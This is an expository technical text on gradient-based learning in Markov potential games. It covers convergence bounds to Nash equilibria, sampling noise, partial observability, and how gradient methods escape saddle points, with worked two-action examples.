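In a Markov potential game, the agents' separate updates together amount to gradient ascent on the potential. Leonardos and colleagues prove in two steps that this leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium. They show that ascent makes the gradient small, and that when the gradient is small, no agent can gain much by changing only its own policy. Most of the ideas appear in the proof for exact gradients. Learning from samples adds noise, which requires conditions on exploration and step sizes.

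### Ascent makes the gradient small

Gradient ascent can overshoot if the gradient changes abruptly, so the proof begins by limiting how fast it changes. A function is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. For the potential of a game with $n$ agents and at most $A_{\max}$ actions per agent, Leonardos and colleagues obtain

$$\beta=\frac{2n\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

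This grows with the number of agents times the number of actions per agent, not with the number of joint actions, which is nearly ten million for ten agents with five actions each. The formula can't be right for very small $\gamma$, because it gives zero at $\gamma=0$, where the gradient $(3q-1,\,3p-1)$ of the two-action game still changes with $p$ and $q$. For $\gamma$ near 1, the usual case, the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$ dominates.

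Suppose all agents use the step size $\eta=1/\beta$ and project back onto valid probabilities. Let $G_t=(\pi^{t+1}-\pi^t)/\eta$ be the movement in update $t$ per unit of step size, which equals the gradient when the projection changes nothing. Smoothness then guarantees

$$\Phi(\pi^{t+1})-\Phi(\pi^t)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\|G_t\|^2 .$$

The potential can't rise by more than its total range $\Phi_{\max}$, so the smallest $\|G_t\|^2$ over $T$ updates is at most $2\beta\Phi_{\max}/T$. This means $2\beta\Phi_{\max}/\delta^2$ updates are enough for some $\|G_t\|$ to be at most $\delta$. After that update, the potential rises at a rate of at most $2\delta$ in any allowed direction. One $\delta$ comes from the size of $G_t$, and the other from the change in the gradient during the step.

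### A small gradient leaves little to gain alone

A function can have a small gradient far below its maximum. Gradient domination rules this out for one agent at a time. With the other agents' policies fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Let $A_i(s,a)$ be its averaged advantage, the amount it would gain by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then returning to its current policy, averaged over what the others do. If $\pi_i^*$ is its best response and $\pi^*=(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i})$, its gain from switching is

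$$V_i^{\pi^*}-V_i^{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\rho^{\pi^*}(s)\sum_a\pi_i^*(a\mid s)\,A_i(s,a).$$

This sum weights the advantages by how often the new policy would visit each state. The gradient contains the same advantages, weighted by how often the current policy visits each state. Replacing the inner sum by $\max_a A_i(s,a)$ can only increase the total. This maximum is never negative, because the advantages average to zero under the current policy. Changing the weights therefore costs at most the largest ratio between them, which gives the agent-wise inequality

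$$V_i^{\pi^*}-V_i^{\pi}\;\le\;\frac{M_i}{1-\gamma}\;\max_{\pi_i'}\sum_{s,a}\big(\pi_i'(a\mid s)-\pi_i(a\mid s)\big)\,\frac{\partial\Phi_\mu(\pi)}{\partial\pi_i(a\mid s)},\qquad M_i=\max_s\frac{d_\rho^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

Here training draws starting states from $\mu$, and evaluation draws them from $\rho$, which is also the distribution used for the values on the left. The factor $M_i$ is called the distribution mismatch.

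An example with a single agent shows why the mismatch matters. Suppose the agent starts in a hallway, where it can stop for a reward of 1 or enter a room. In the room, one action gives a reward of 10 and the other gives nothing, and then play ends. The agent's current policy is to stop in the hallway and, if it were ever in the room, to choose the action that gives nothing. Entering looks worse than stopping because the agent would then earn nothing, and the gradient for the room is zero because the agent never goes there. The policy is therefore stationary but far from optimal. If 1 per cent of training runs start in the room, the agent gets a weak signal to choose the better action there, and the mismatch factor for the room is about 100.

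*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) tightens the factor by comparing the states that the current policy visits with only those that a best response would visit, using the most favourable best response if there are several. It also extends the inequality to objectives that are not sums of rewards, such as visiting many different states.

If $D$ is the largest mismatch over all policies and $S$ the number of states, a joint policy whose gradient is at most $\epsilon$ in every allowed direction has a Nash gap of at most about $\sqrt S\,D\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Combining this with the ascent argument, Leonardos and colleagues find that the Nash gap falls to $\epsilon$ within

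$$T=\frac{16\,n\gamma\,D^2S\,A_{\max}\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\epsilon^2}$$

updates.

The constants are very pessimistic. Leonardos and colleagues ran an experiment in which eight agents chose among four locations in a game with two states and $\gamma=0.99$. The formula gives more than $10^{13}$ updates for this game even if $D$, $\Phi_{\max}$ and $\epsilon$ are all 1, and the theorem's step size is about $1.6\times10^{-8}$. The experiment used a step size of $10^{-4}$, about 6,000 times larger, and all ten runs reached a deterministic Nash equilibrium. The agents did not converge consistently with a step size of $10^{-3}$, so the step size does have a limit, but it is far above the theorem's.

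The agent-wise inequality does not extend to a change by several agents at once. The gain from such a change depends on the advantages of joint actions, but the gradient contains only averaged advantages of each agent's own actions. At $(0,0)$ in the two-action game, the reward rises by 1 if both agents switch to a, but falls by 1 if only one does. The best joint gain is therefore 1, while the right-hand side of a joint inequality would be the maximum of $-p'-q'$ over valid probabilities, which is 0, so no finite factor can make the inequality hold. For a central controller, (a,a) is a single action with its own probability, so its advantage appears in the gradient.

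### What sampling adds

Leonardos and colleagues estimate the gradient from runs of random length, which continue with probability $\gamma$ after every step. Play reaches step $k$ with probability $\gamma^k$, so the plain sum of rewards has the same expectation as the infinite discounted sum:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{T}r_k\Big]=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbb E[r_k].$$

The stopping rule does not depend on the policies, so it adds nothing to the score function. Multiplying the sum of rewards by the sum of scores therefore gives an unbiased gradient estimate. At $\gamma=0.99$ a run lasts 100 steps on average. With a fixed cut-off, the agents would need 459 steps to be sure of missing less than 1 per cent of the largest possible value. The random length takes fewer steps on average but adds noise, because some runs are much longer than others. In their experiment, Leonardos and colleagues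 used runs of 20 steps, which contain only 18 per cent of the discounted weight at $\gamma=0.99$, so the experiment did not test this estimator.

The gradient estimate gets noisier as a policy becomes nearly deterministic. Suppose that in the two-action game agent 1 plays a with probability 0.01, agent 2 plays a with probability 0.5, and agent 1 adjusts its probability directly. On average, one round in 200 gives (a,a) and a gradient estimate of $2/0.01=200$. Nearly half the rounds give (b,b) and an estimate of about $-1$, and the rest give an estimate of 0. The average is the correct slope of 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 14.

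If each agent explores by picking an action uniformly at random with probability $\alpha$, the mean squared size of its estimate is at most $24A_{\max}^2/\big(\alpha(1-\gamma)^4\big)$. With a constant step size $\eta$, the squared gradient after $T$ updates, at the best of the policies visited, is then at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{\alpha}.$$

More training shrinks the first term but not the second, which comes from noise. Reducing the whole expression to $\epsilon^2$ therefore requires $\eta$ of order $\epsilon^2\alpha$ and $T$ of order $1/(\epsilon^4\alpha)$. Leonardos and colleagues set $\alpha=\epsilon^2$, so the step size is of order $\epsilon^4$ and the number of updates is of order $1/\epsilon^6$, with one run per update.

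This choice of $\alpha$ seems stricter than necessary. Random actions reduce the agents' payoffs by an amount proportional to $\alpha$, so exploration of order $\epsilon$ should be enough, and the same calculation then gives $1/\epsilon^5$. The formula for the number of updates also has a factor of $1-\gamma$ in the numerator, so the number falls as the agents look further ahead, whereas with exact gradients it grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$. The proof appears to use the distance moved where it should use that distance divided by the step length. This affects the constants but not the power of $\epsilon$.

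The guarantee for sampled gradients holds in expectation. To make it hold with probability $1-\delta$, Leonardos and colleagues multiply the number of updates by $1/\delta^4$, which is 160,000 for $\delta=0.05$. They note that averaging several runs per update would greatly improve the dependence on $\delta$.

The step sizes have to shrink for the noise to vanish entirely. Usually, the step sizes $\eta_t$ must add up to infinity, so the agents can still travel any distance, and the sum of $\eta_t^2/\alpha_t$ must be finite, so the accumulated noise stays bounded. Steps of $t^{-3/4}$ with exploration of $t^{-1/4}$ meet both conditions. Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos proved in 2017 that, in one-state potential games without special coincidences among the payoffs, agents who see only their own payoffs converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1 if exploration decreases suitably. *Last-Iterate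 Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) reviews this and later results on where learning settles.

Many algorithms replace the sampled return with a critic, a second learned function that estimates action values. The critic has to learn faster than the policies change, or its estimates will describe policies that the agents no longer use. Zhang and colleagues analyse such a method for agents in a network that maximise average reward. If policy steps shrink as $t^{-a}$ and critic steps as $t^{-b}$, they require $1/2<b<1$ and $(1+b)/2<a<1$. The smallest expected squared gradient over $T$ steps then falls as $T^{-(1-a)}$, which is always slower than $T^{-1/4}$. Their bound is better for fixed step sizes chosen for a known training length. With policy steps of $T^{-3/5}$ and critic steps of $T^{-2/5}$, the average squared gradient falls at a rate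 of about $T^{-2/5}$. Two errors remain however long the agents train, one because the critic can't represent the values exactly and one because each agent uses information only from its neighbourhood.

### Which policy the guarantee is about

Leonardos and colleagues guarantee that at least one of the first $T$ policies is an approximate equilibrium, but it may not be the last one. The Nash gap can rise during learning even while the reward improves. In the two-action game, agents that start at $(1/2,1/2)$ and take exact gradient steps of size $1/3$ move to $(2/3,2/3)$ and then to $(1,1)$. Their reward rises from 0.75 to 1 to 2, while the Nash gap rises from 0.25 to 0.33 and then falls to 0. For exact gradients, Barakat and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero as learning continues, but this alone does not show that the policies converge to a single point.

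When the updates use samples, the agents need a rule for choosing which policy to keep. Barakat and colleagues pick one at random from the run and bound its expected Nash gap. Xiong and Singh (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints*, estimate each policy's gap and return the policy with the lowest estimate. Averaging the policies can produce one that isn't an equilibrium, even when the originals are. For example, neither agent can gain by deviating alone at $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$, but at their average, $(1/2,1/2)$, either agent could gain 0.25 that way.

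### How fast the best methods are

Later work has reduced the number of samples needed, usually by giving the agents more information or restricting the games. The last column of the table shows how much this number grows when the target $\epsilon$ becomes ten times smaller.

| Result | Cost of a Nash gap of order $\epsilon$ | Main requirements | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues, exact | $1/\epsilon^2$ updates | Exact gradients, starting states that cover the game | 100 |
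| Leonardos and colleagues, sampled | $1/\epsilon^6$ updates | One random-length run per update, exploration of $\epsilon^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| Barakat and colleagues, simulator | $1/\epsilon^4$ samples | A simulator that can start in any state | 10,000 |
| Barakat and colleagues, ordinary play | $1/\epsilon^5$ samples | Batches of runs, exploration of order $\epsilon$ | 100,000 |
| Xiong and Singh | $1/\epsilon$ updates, $1/\epsilon^{11/4}$ samples | Shared data, a clear best action throughout learning | 10 updates, 560 samples |

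All five results assume that a potential exists and that the agents observe the state. Barakat and colleagues also assume that every policy visits every state with positive probability, and that each agent's objective changes smoothly with how often the agents visit each state and take each action.

The simulator reduces the number of runs by a factor of $1/\epsilon$ because it removes the need for exploration. To find the value of an action in a state, an agent starts the simulator there and takes that action, so it never has to divide by a small probability. Each of the $1/\epsilon^2$ updates then needs a batch of order $1/\epsilon^2$ runs. In ordinary play, the variance grows as $1/\alpha$, and with $\alpha$ of order $\epsilon$, each batch needs about $1/\epsilon^3$ runs.

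*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) credits Mao and colleagues with a 2022 rate of $1/\epsilon^{4.5}$, which has a lower exponent than Barakat and colleagues' rate for ordinary play. Mao and colleagues achieved this by reducing the variance of the gradient estimate, but Barakat and colleagues' result applies to a wider class of objectives. Xiong and Singh list the rate of Leonardos and colleagues as $1/\epsilon^5$, but Leonardos and colleagues' theorem states $1/\epsilon^6$.

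Xiong and Singh's agents use natural policy gradient. In a one-state game, each update multiplies an action's probability by $\exp(\eta\,\ell_i(a))$, where $\ell_i(a)$ is the action's expected reward, and then rescales. Following Sun and colleagues, Xiong and Singh assume that throughout learning each agent gives its best actions a total probability of at least $c$, and that the expected reward of these actions exceeds that of the next best by at least $\Delta$. Under these assumptions, each update raises the potential by an amount proportional to the Nash gap rather than its square, so $2/\epsilon$ updates are enough. The agents pool their data about $1/\epsilon^{3/4}$ times, collecting about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples each time, and reweight old samples in between.

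In the theorem, the average Nash gap is proportional to $1+1/(c\Delta)$, which depends on the path that learning takes. In the two-action game, agent 1's advantage for its better action is $|3q-1|$. Starting at $(0.5,0.5)$ gives $c=\Delta=0.5$ and a factor of 5. Starting at $(0.34,0.34)$, close to the saddle, gives a factor of 148. If the agents start at $(0.9,0.2)$ and take very small steps, $q$ has to pass through 1/3, where agent 1's two actions are equally good, so no positive $\Delta$ holds for the whole path. When $c$ is tiny, learning with softmax policies can take exponentially long. The method is fast when $c\Delta$ is large, but nobody can check before training whether a positive $\Delta$ will hold along the path.

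At the other extreme, Etesami assumes very little about what the agents observe. In the fully online version, play never restarts. At each step, every agent sees the state and its own realised cost, and updates its policy only for that state. The average Nash gap falls as $T^{-2/15}$, so reducing this part of the gap to $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^{7.5}$ steps. If the agents hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the rate improves to $T^{-1/4}$.

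Etesami's bounds replace the distribution mismatch, which can equal or exceed the number of states, with error terms that do not shrink with training. One of these terms measures how strongly a single agent's action can change the distribution of the next state, and it remains even when the game has an exact potential and the estimates are unbiased. The bounds are therefore most useful when individual agents have little influence on the state.

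Without a potential, even a slow general guarantee of this kind is unlikely. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so an efficient method would also solve a large class of problems with no known efficient solution. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) studies games with arbitrary rewards in which each agent controls its own state. It proves convergence at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$ to an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint behaviour from which no agent would gain by committing in advance to a fixed alternative. This equilibrium describes the whole history of play, so it can contain correlations that no product policy reproduces. In the two-action game, using a fair coin to select (a,a) or (b,b) is such an equilibrium and earns 1.5, but agents who independently play a and b with equal probability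 earn only 0.75.

### When an agent cannot see the state

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the link from stationary points to Nash equilibria fails. A process is at L, M or R, and the agent can't see which. Pushing left moves the process from R to M or from M to L, and keeps it at L if it is already there. Pushing right does the reverse. The team earns 1 at L or R and nothing at M. The agent's policy is a single number $p$, the probability of pushing left.

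In the long run, the shares of time spent at the three positions satisfy

$$d(L)=\frac{p}{1-p}\,d(M),\qquad d(R)=\frac{1-p}{p}\,d(M).$$

They add up to 1, so the average reward is

$$J(p)=1-d(M)=1-\Big(1+\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)^{-1}.$$

At $p=1/2$ the process spends a third of its time at each position and the team earns $2/3$. The advantage of pushing left is $1/3$ at L, $0$ at M and $-1/3$ at R. The agent can't tell these positions apart, so its gradient depends only on the average advantage, which is zero. But changing $p$ to $1/4$ raises the reward to $10/13$, a gain of $4/39$, or about 0.10. The reward approaches 1 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so the agent can gain up to $1/3$.

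The proof of gradient domination fails at the step that takes the best action separately in each state. Here that means pushing left at L and right at R, which gives an average advantage of $2/9$. But the agent has to use the same probabilities in every state, and for a small change in $p$ the gain at one end cancels the loss at the other. A large change helps because it also changes how much time the process spends in each state. An agent that nearly always pushes left is nearly always at L, where pushing left is the best action.

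This stationary point is not a trap for a noisy learner, however, because $p=1/2$ is the minimum of $J$. Any random error moves the agent off it, and the gradient then carries it on towards $p=0$ or $p=1$. Halving the reward at R creates a real trap. The average reward becomes

$$J(p)=\frac{p^2+\tfrac12(1-p)^2}{1-p+p^2},$$

which has its minimum at $p=2-\sqrt3\approx0.27$. With exact gradients, an agent that starts below this value learns to push right every time and earns 1/2, although pushing left every time would earn 1. Its policy is then a local optimum with a Nash gap of 1/2.

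Memory can restore the link in some games. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies agents that each control a separate state, receive noisy observations of it, and interact only through their rewards. Each agent bases its actions on its last $m$ observations and the actions between them. The central assumption is filter stability, which means that if an agent starts with two different beliefs about its state, each further action and observation reduces the difference between them by at least a fixed fraction. Short histories then lose little information, and treating them as states gives a game that nearly has a potential. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that independent learners reach an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, provided that play visits these histories often enough.

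The number of histories can still be large. If each step halves the difference in beliefs, seven steps reduce it to below 1 per cent, but an agent with three possible observations and two actions then has about 840,000 histories. The assumption also excludes the process with positions L, M and R, because an agent that alternates between pushing left and right never finds out whether it started at L or R.

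### A Nash equilibrium that is a saddle

Even with full observation and exact gradients, the argument can't exclude the saddle of the two-action game at $(1/3,1/3)$, because the saddle is a Nash equilibrium. Reaching it would satisfy any theorem that guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium, although it yields only a third of the best reward. Xiong and Singh call an approximate Nash equilibrium of a common-payoff game an agent-wise local maximum, and the saddle fits this definition too.

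Agents can also converge to the saddle. With exact gradients and small steps, every start on the line $p+q=2/3$ leads there. From $(0.5,0.17)$, just off that line, the agents first approach the saddle and then turn towards $(1,1)$. Their Nash gap falls from about 0.42 to 0.07 as they pass the saddle, rises to about 0.33, and then goes to zero. For $\epsilon=0.07$, a theorem that guarantees an approximate equilibrium at some point in the run is already satisfied when they pass the saddle, where their reward is 2/3. The saddle and $(1,1)$ differ in the curvature of the reward when both agents move together, which the Nash gap does not measure.

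## How gradient methods escape saddle points

In the two-action game, let $s=p+q-\tfrac23$ measure how far the agents have moved together from the saddle at $(1/3,1/3)$, and let $d=p-q$ be the difference between them. A gradient step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta(3q-1)$ to $p$ and $\eta(3p-1)$ to $q$, which gives

$$s_{t+1}=(1+3\eta)\,s_t,\qquad d_{t+1}=(1-3\eta)\,d_t.$$

The numbers 3 and $-3$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. With $\eta=0.1$, each step increases $s$ by 30 per cent and reduces $d$ by 30 per cent. A displacement of $s=0.001$ grows to 0.1 in about 18 steps, while $d$ shrinks to less than 0.2 per cent of its original size.

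Agents reach the saddle only if they start with $s$ exactly zero, on the line $p+q=2/3$. Starting very close to the line delays escape only slightly, because each tenfold reduction in the initial $s$ adds only about nine steps. If the agents start at a uniformly random point of the square, $s$ is within a millionth of zero with probability about 1.3 in a million, and even from $s=10^{-6}$ it takes only 44 steps for $s$ to reach 0.1.

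Functions with many parameters are harder to analyse because their curvature varies from point to point and a run may pass many saddles. Optimisation papers usually study how to minimise a function, but reversing the function's sign turns each of their results into one about ascent.

### Random starting points

*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proves that a random start is enough to keep exact gradient ascent from converging to any given strict saddle, with probability one. The result assumes that the objective $f$ is $L$-smooth and has continuous second derivatives, that the step size is constant and below $1/L$, and that the distribution of starting points has a density.

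The proof begins close to the saddle, where the function is nearly quadratic. A step multiplies the displacement in a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by about $1+\eta\lambda$, so the displacement grows if $\lambda$ is positive. The stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems shows that the points that stay near the saddle forever lie on a smooth surface with at least one dimension fewer than the whole space, so the surface has zero volume. In the two-action game, this surface is the line $p+q=2/3$.

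A run that starts far away and converges to the saddle must eventually land on this surface. Its starting point therefore belongs to the set obtained by running some number of updates backwards from the surface. The limit on the step size ensures that this is possible. If two points $\theta$ and $\theta'$ led to the same next point, smoothness would give

$$\|\theta-\theta'\|=\eta\,\|\nabla f(\theta)-\nabla f(\theta')\|\le\eta L\,\|\theta-\theta'\|,$$

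which is impossible for $\eta L<1$ unless the points are the same. The reversed update is also smooth, so it turns a set of zero volume into another set of zero volume. There is one such set for each number of steps, and together these countably many sets still have zero volume.

In the two-action game $L=3$, so the theorem requires $\eta<1/3$. At $\eta=1/3$, $d$ becomes zero after one step, and all joint policies with the same $p+q$ land on the same point. The update then has no inverse, so the proof fails, although in this game the joint policies on the line are still the only ones that converge to the saddle.

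Lee and colleagues' argument covers finitely or countably many saddles. Symmetry in a problem can produce a continuous curve of saddles, and a union of uncountably many sets of zero volume can have positive volume. Panageas and Piliouras (2016) handle this case by surrounding each saddle with a ball in which the local argument works, then showing that countably many of these balls cover all the saddles. One of their examples is $2xy+2xz-2x-y-z$, which has a strict saddle at every point of the line $(1/2,w,1-w)$.

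They also show that the smoothness condition needs to hold only on an open convex set that the updates never leave. The curvature of the function $x^2/2+y^4/4-y^2/2$ has no upper limit, but for $|x|<1$ and $|y|<2$ it is at most 11, and descent steps of size $1/12$ stay in this region. Random starts in the region therefore lead to one of the two minima, at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, with probability 1. Only starts with $y=0$ lead to the saddle at the origin.

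*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* shows that a strict saddle is almost never the limit, but a run might have no limit at all. For a run that stays bounded, Lee and colleagues obtain convergence from the Łojasiewicz inequality,

$$\|\nabla f(\theta)\|\ge m\,|f(\theta)-f(\theta^*)|^{a}\quad\text{near a stationary point }\theta^*,$$

for some $m>0$ and $0\le a<1$. The inequality stops the gradient from becoming too small while there is still progress to make, and this keeps the total distance travelled finite. Every analytic function satisfies it, including any polynomial. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the stable manifold argument to other algorithms, such as mirror descent and methods that update one block of coordinates at a time.

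These results do not bound how long an escape may take. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) restates the theorem with the warning that almost-sure convergence may be slow.

### Noise along the escape direction

A random start adds randomness to a run only once, while noisy gradients add it at every step. According to Lee and colleagues, Robin Pemantle showed in 1990 that stochastic gradient methods avoid strict saddles if the noise has mean zero and enough variance in every direction.

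The two-action game shows why noise makes convergence to a saddle so unlikely. Suppose the step sizes $\eta_t$ shrink but add up to infinity, and let $\xi_t$ be the noise in the direction of $s$. Then

$$s_{t+1}=(1+3\eta_t)\,s_t+\eta_t\,\xi_t .$$

Let $G_t$ be the product of the growth factors $1+3\eta_k$ for all steps $k$ before $t$. Dividing by it gives

$$\frac{s_t}{G_t}=s_0+\sum_{k<t}\frac{\eta_k\,\xi_k}{G_{k+1}}.$$

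Since $G_t$ grows without limit, $s_t$ can approach zero only if the infinite sum on the right equals exactly $-s_0$. If the noise terms are independent and their variance does not shrink to zero, this has probability zero. Pemantle's theorem also covers curvature that varies and noise that depends on the current point.

The noise has to act in the escape direction. If $\xi_t$ were always zero, agents on the line $p+q=2/3$ would go to the saddle however noisy $d$ was. Whether sampled policy gradients have noise in the escape direction depends on the game and the policies. For a single agent, Zhang and colleagues ensure this noise by requiring rewards of one sign and scores that vary in every direction of parameter space. Their algorithm also periodically takes a larger step to help it escape.

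*On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, 2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent avoids strict saddles with probability 1 for a very broad range of step-size schedules, including when the saddles form a continuous set. It also shows that with steps of order $1/n^p$, the method approaches well-behaved local optima at a rate of $1/n^p$, and therefore suggests ending training with a phase of shrinking steps.

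If the agents start exactly at the saddle with $\eta=0.1$ and noise changes $s$ by about 0.001 at each step, the typical size of $s$ reaches 0.1 in about 17 steps. The noise provides the initial displacement, and the gradient then increases it.

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, turned this idea into a bound on the number of steps. Their algorithm adds a random vector of length 1 to each gradient estimate, so there is noise in every direction. They assume that the function is bounded, that its gradient and Hessian change at limited rates, and that the error of each gradient estimate is bounded. They also need a stronger form of the strict saddle property. At every point, at least one of these conditions must hold:

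- the gradient has length at least $\epsilon$;
- some direction has positive curvature of at least $\gamma$;
- a local optimum lies within distance $\delta$, and the function curves downwards in every direction around it by at least a fixed amount.

This rules out points that are nearly flat in every direction but far from any local optimum. The proof treats the three cases separately. Where the gradient is large enough, a single step improves the function by order $\eta^2$ on average. Near a saddle, the noise and the curvature together improve it by order $\eta$ on average within about $1/\eta$ steps. Near a local optimum, the run is very likely to stay there for a long time. A bounded function cannot keep improving, so the run must reach a local optimum. After about $1/\eta^2$ steps, it is within a distance of order $\sqrt\eta$ of one, ignoring logarithmic factors, with probability as close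 to 1 as desired.

The constants in this bound depend polynomially on the number of parameters, so the time is not exponential, but it can still be very long for a large model. Ge and colleagues add that the extra noise is unnecessary if the gradient estimates already vary enough in every direction.

### Perturbing only when the gradient is small

Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) showed in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* that adding noise occasionally, rather than at every step, is enough, and that the time needed then depends on the number of parameters only through powers of its logarithm. In *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) simplified the proof and extended the results to sampled gradients.

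Their target is an approximate second-order stationary point, where

$$\|\nabla f(\theta)\|\le\epsilon\quad\text{and no direction has curvature above }\sqrt{\rho\,\epsilon}.$$

Here $\rho$ limits how fast the Hessian changes. The algorithm takes ordinary gradient steps until the gradient is at most $\epsilon$. It then moves to a random point in a small ball around the current one, unless it has done so recently, and resumes its ordinary steps. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the best value of $f$ and the starting value, then after about

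$$\frac{L\,\Delta}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least half the points visited are approximate second-order stationary points, with high probability. Ordinary gradient ascent needs about as many steps just to find a point with a small gradient.

The proof uses the fact that a run cannot travel far without improving the function. If $t$ exact gradient steps of size $\eta\le1/L$ improve $f$ by $\Delta f$, the ascent bound for smooth functions implies that the run ends within $\sqrt{2\eta t\,\Delta f}$ of its start.

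If two runs start at points in the ball that differ only along the escape direction, the distance between them grows exponentially and soon becomes too large for both to have stayed near the saddle. At least one must have moved away and improved $f$. The starting points that fail to escape therefore form a very thin slab across the ball, which Jin and colleagues compare to a pancake, and a random point in the ball is unlikely to fall in it. Each escape improves $f$ by at least a fixed amount, so only a limited number of escapes can occur before $f$ reaches its maximum.

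In the two-action game, the slab surrounds the line $p+q=2/3$. Suppose the ball is a disc of radius 0.01 centred on the saddle, and escaping means moving 0.1 away from the saddle along the diagonal $p=q$. With $\eta=0.1$, a random starting point in the disc has about a 0.5 per cent chance of failing to escape within 30 steps, and less than a 0.04 per cent chance of failing to escape within 40.

With sampled gradients, Jin and colleagues add a small amount of noise at every step. The table compares the number of steps needed to reach a stationary point and a second-order stationary point, showing only the dependence on $\epsilon$ and the number of parameters $D$, without logarithmic factors.

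| Gradients | Stationary point | Second-order stationary point |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| Sampled, and each sample's gradient changes smoothly with the parameters | $1/\epsilon^4$ | $1/\epsilon^4$ |
| Sampled, without this smoothness | $1/\epsilon^4$ | $D/\epsilon^4$ |

The tolerance for curvature is much looser than the tolerance for the gradient. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\rho=1$, a point with curvature of up to 0.1 in some direction counts as a success. To exclude a saddle with curvature 0.05, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.0025. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0025 multiplies the bound on the number of steps by 16 with exact gradients and by 256 with sampled gradients.

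### Why a random start can be too slow

A single saddle rarely delays a randomly started run for long. A series of saddles can cause a long delay, because as the run leaves one saddle, it may move closer to the points from which it cannot escape the next. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a function on which this happens repeatedly.

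Suppose a run passes ten saddles in turn and escapes each along a different coordinate. At each saddle, the coordinate for that escape grows by 30 per cent per step and those for later escapes shrink by 30 per cent, as in the two-action game with $\eta=0.1$. The run leaves the saddle once the growing coordinate reaches 0.1. If the first coordinate starts at 0.001 and the others at 0.1, the first escape takes 18 steps. By then the second coordinate has shrunk to about 0.00016, so the second escape takes about 24 more steps. The third coordinate shrinks for more than 40 steps before its escape begins, and then takes nearly 60 to grow back to 0.1. Each further saddle multiplies the total time by about 2.4, so passing all ten takes about 41,000 steps. If a small perturbation restored each coordinate to about 0.001 when the run reached its saddle, each escape would take about 18 steps, and all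 ten would take about 180.

In Du and colleagues' construction, each saddle multiplies the total time by at least $(L+\gamma)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ sets the curvature along the escape direction and $L$ sets the curvature that shrinks the other coordinates. They join the quadratic pieces smoothly and add mirror images so that descent from any starting point in a cube around the origin meets the same series of saddles. Each series has $D$ saddles, where $D$ is the number of parameters, while the function's range and the bounds on its derivatives grow only polynomially with $D$.

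When exact gradient descent starts at a uniformly random point in the cube with a step size of at most $1/\ell$, it stays away from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in $D$, with probability 1. Here $\ell$ is the smoothness constant of the whole function. Perturbed gradient descent gets close to a local minimum in polynomially many steps, with probability at least $1-e^{-D}$. Exact gradient descent does eventually reach a local minimum, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' theorem.

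Du and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with 5 and 10 parameters. The time plain descent spent at each saddle grew by a steady factor from one saddle to the next, while perturbed descent spent about the same time at each.

The same effect can occur with only two parameters. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, arranged saddles like a staircase, so that gradient descent escapes them alternately to the right and upwards. In simulations with nine saddles, plain gradient descent eventually stopped. One coordinate had come so close to its central value that the computer rounded the difference to zero, which put the run exactly on the line leading into the next saddle. Gradient descent with Gaussian noise reached the minimum. The function does not have continuous second derivatives, so Lee and colleagues' theorem does not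 apply to it.

These functions are artificial, and Du and colleagues note that plain gradient descent is efficient on some other non-convex problems. In their construction, the minimum lies outside the region of starting points, and they leave open whether gradient descent can be this slow when the minimum lies inside it. They also expect stochastic gradient descent to need exponential time in the worst case if its noise is missing in some directions. A proof that relies only on a random start, or on noise that may be missing in the escape direction, can therefore show where learning ends but not how long it takes.

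### Weaker smoothness and no noise

The time bounds above assume fixed limits on how fast the gradient and the Hessian change, but in experiments, the training objectives of neural networks often violate such limits. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces these limits with ones that depend on the current cost, so both the curvature and its rate of change can be larger where the cost is higher. For example, the curvature of the cost $x^4$ has no overall limit, but its second derivative, $12x^2$, is 12 times the square root of the cost.

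Cao and colleagues choose a step size that is safe at the starting cost and stays safe as long as the cost never rises above that level. A single noisy step can raise the cost, so they group the steps into blocks and show that each block lowers it with high probability until the algorithm finds a suitable point. For perturbed gradient descent and a version of stochastic gradient descent with restarts, they recover the same dependence on $\epsilon$ and the number of parameters as under the usual assumptions. The other constants depend on the starting cost, so a poor start can require very small steps.

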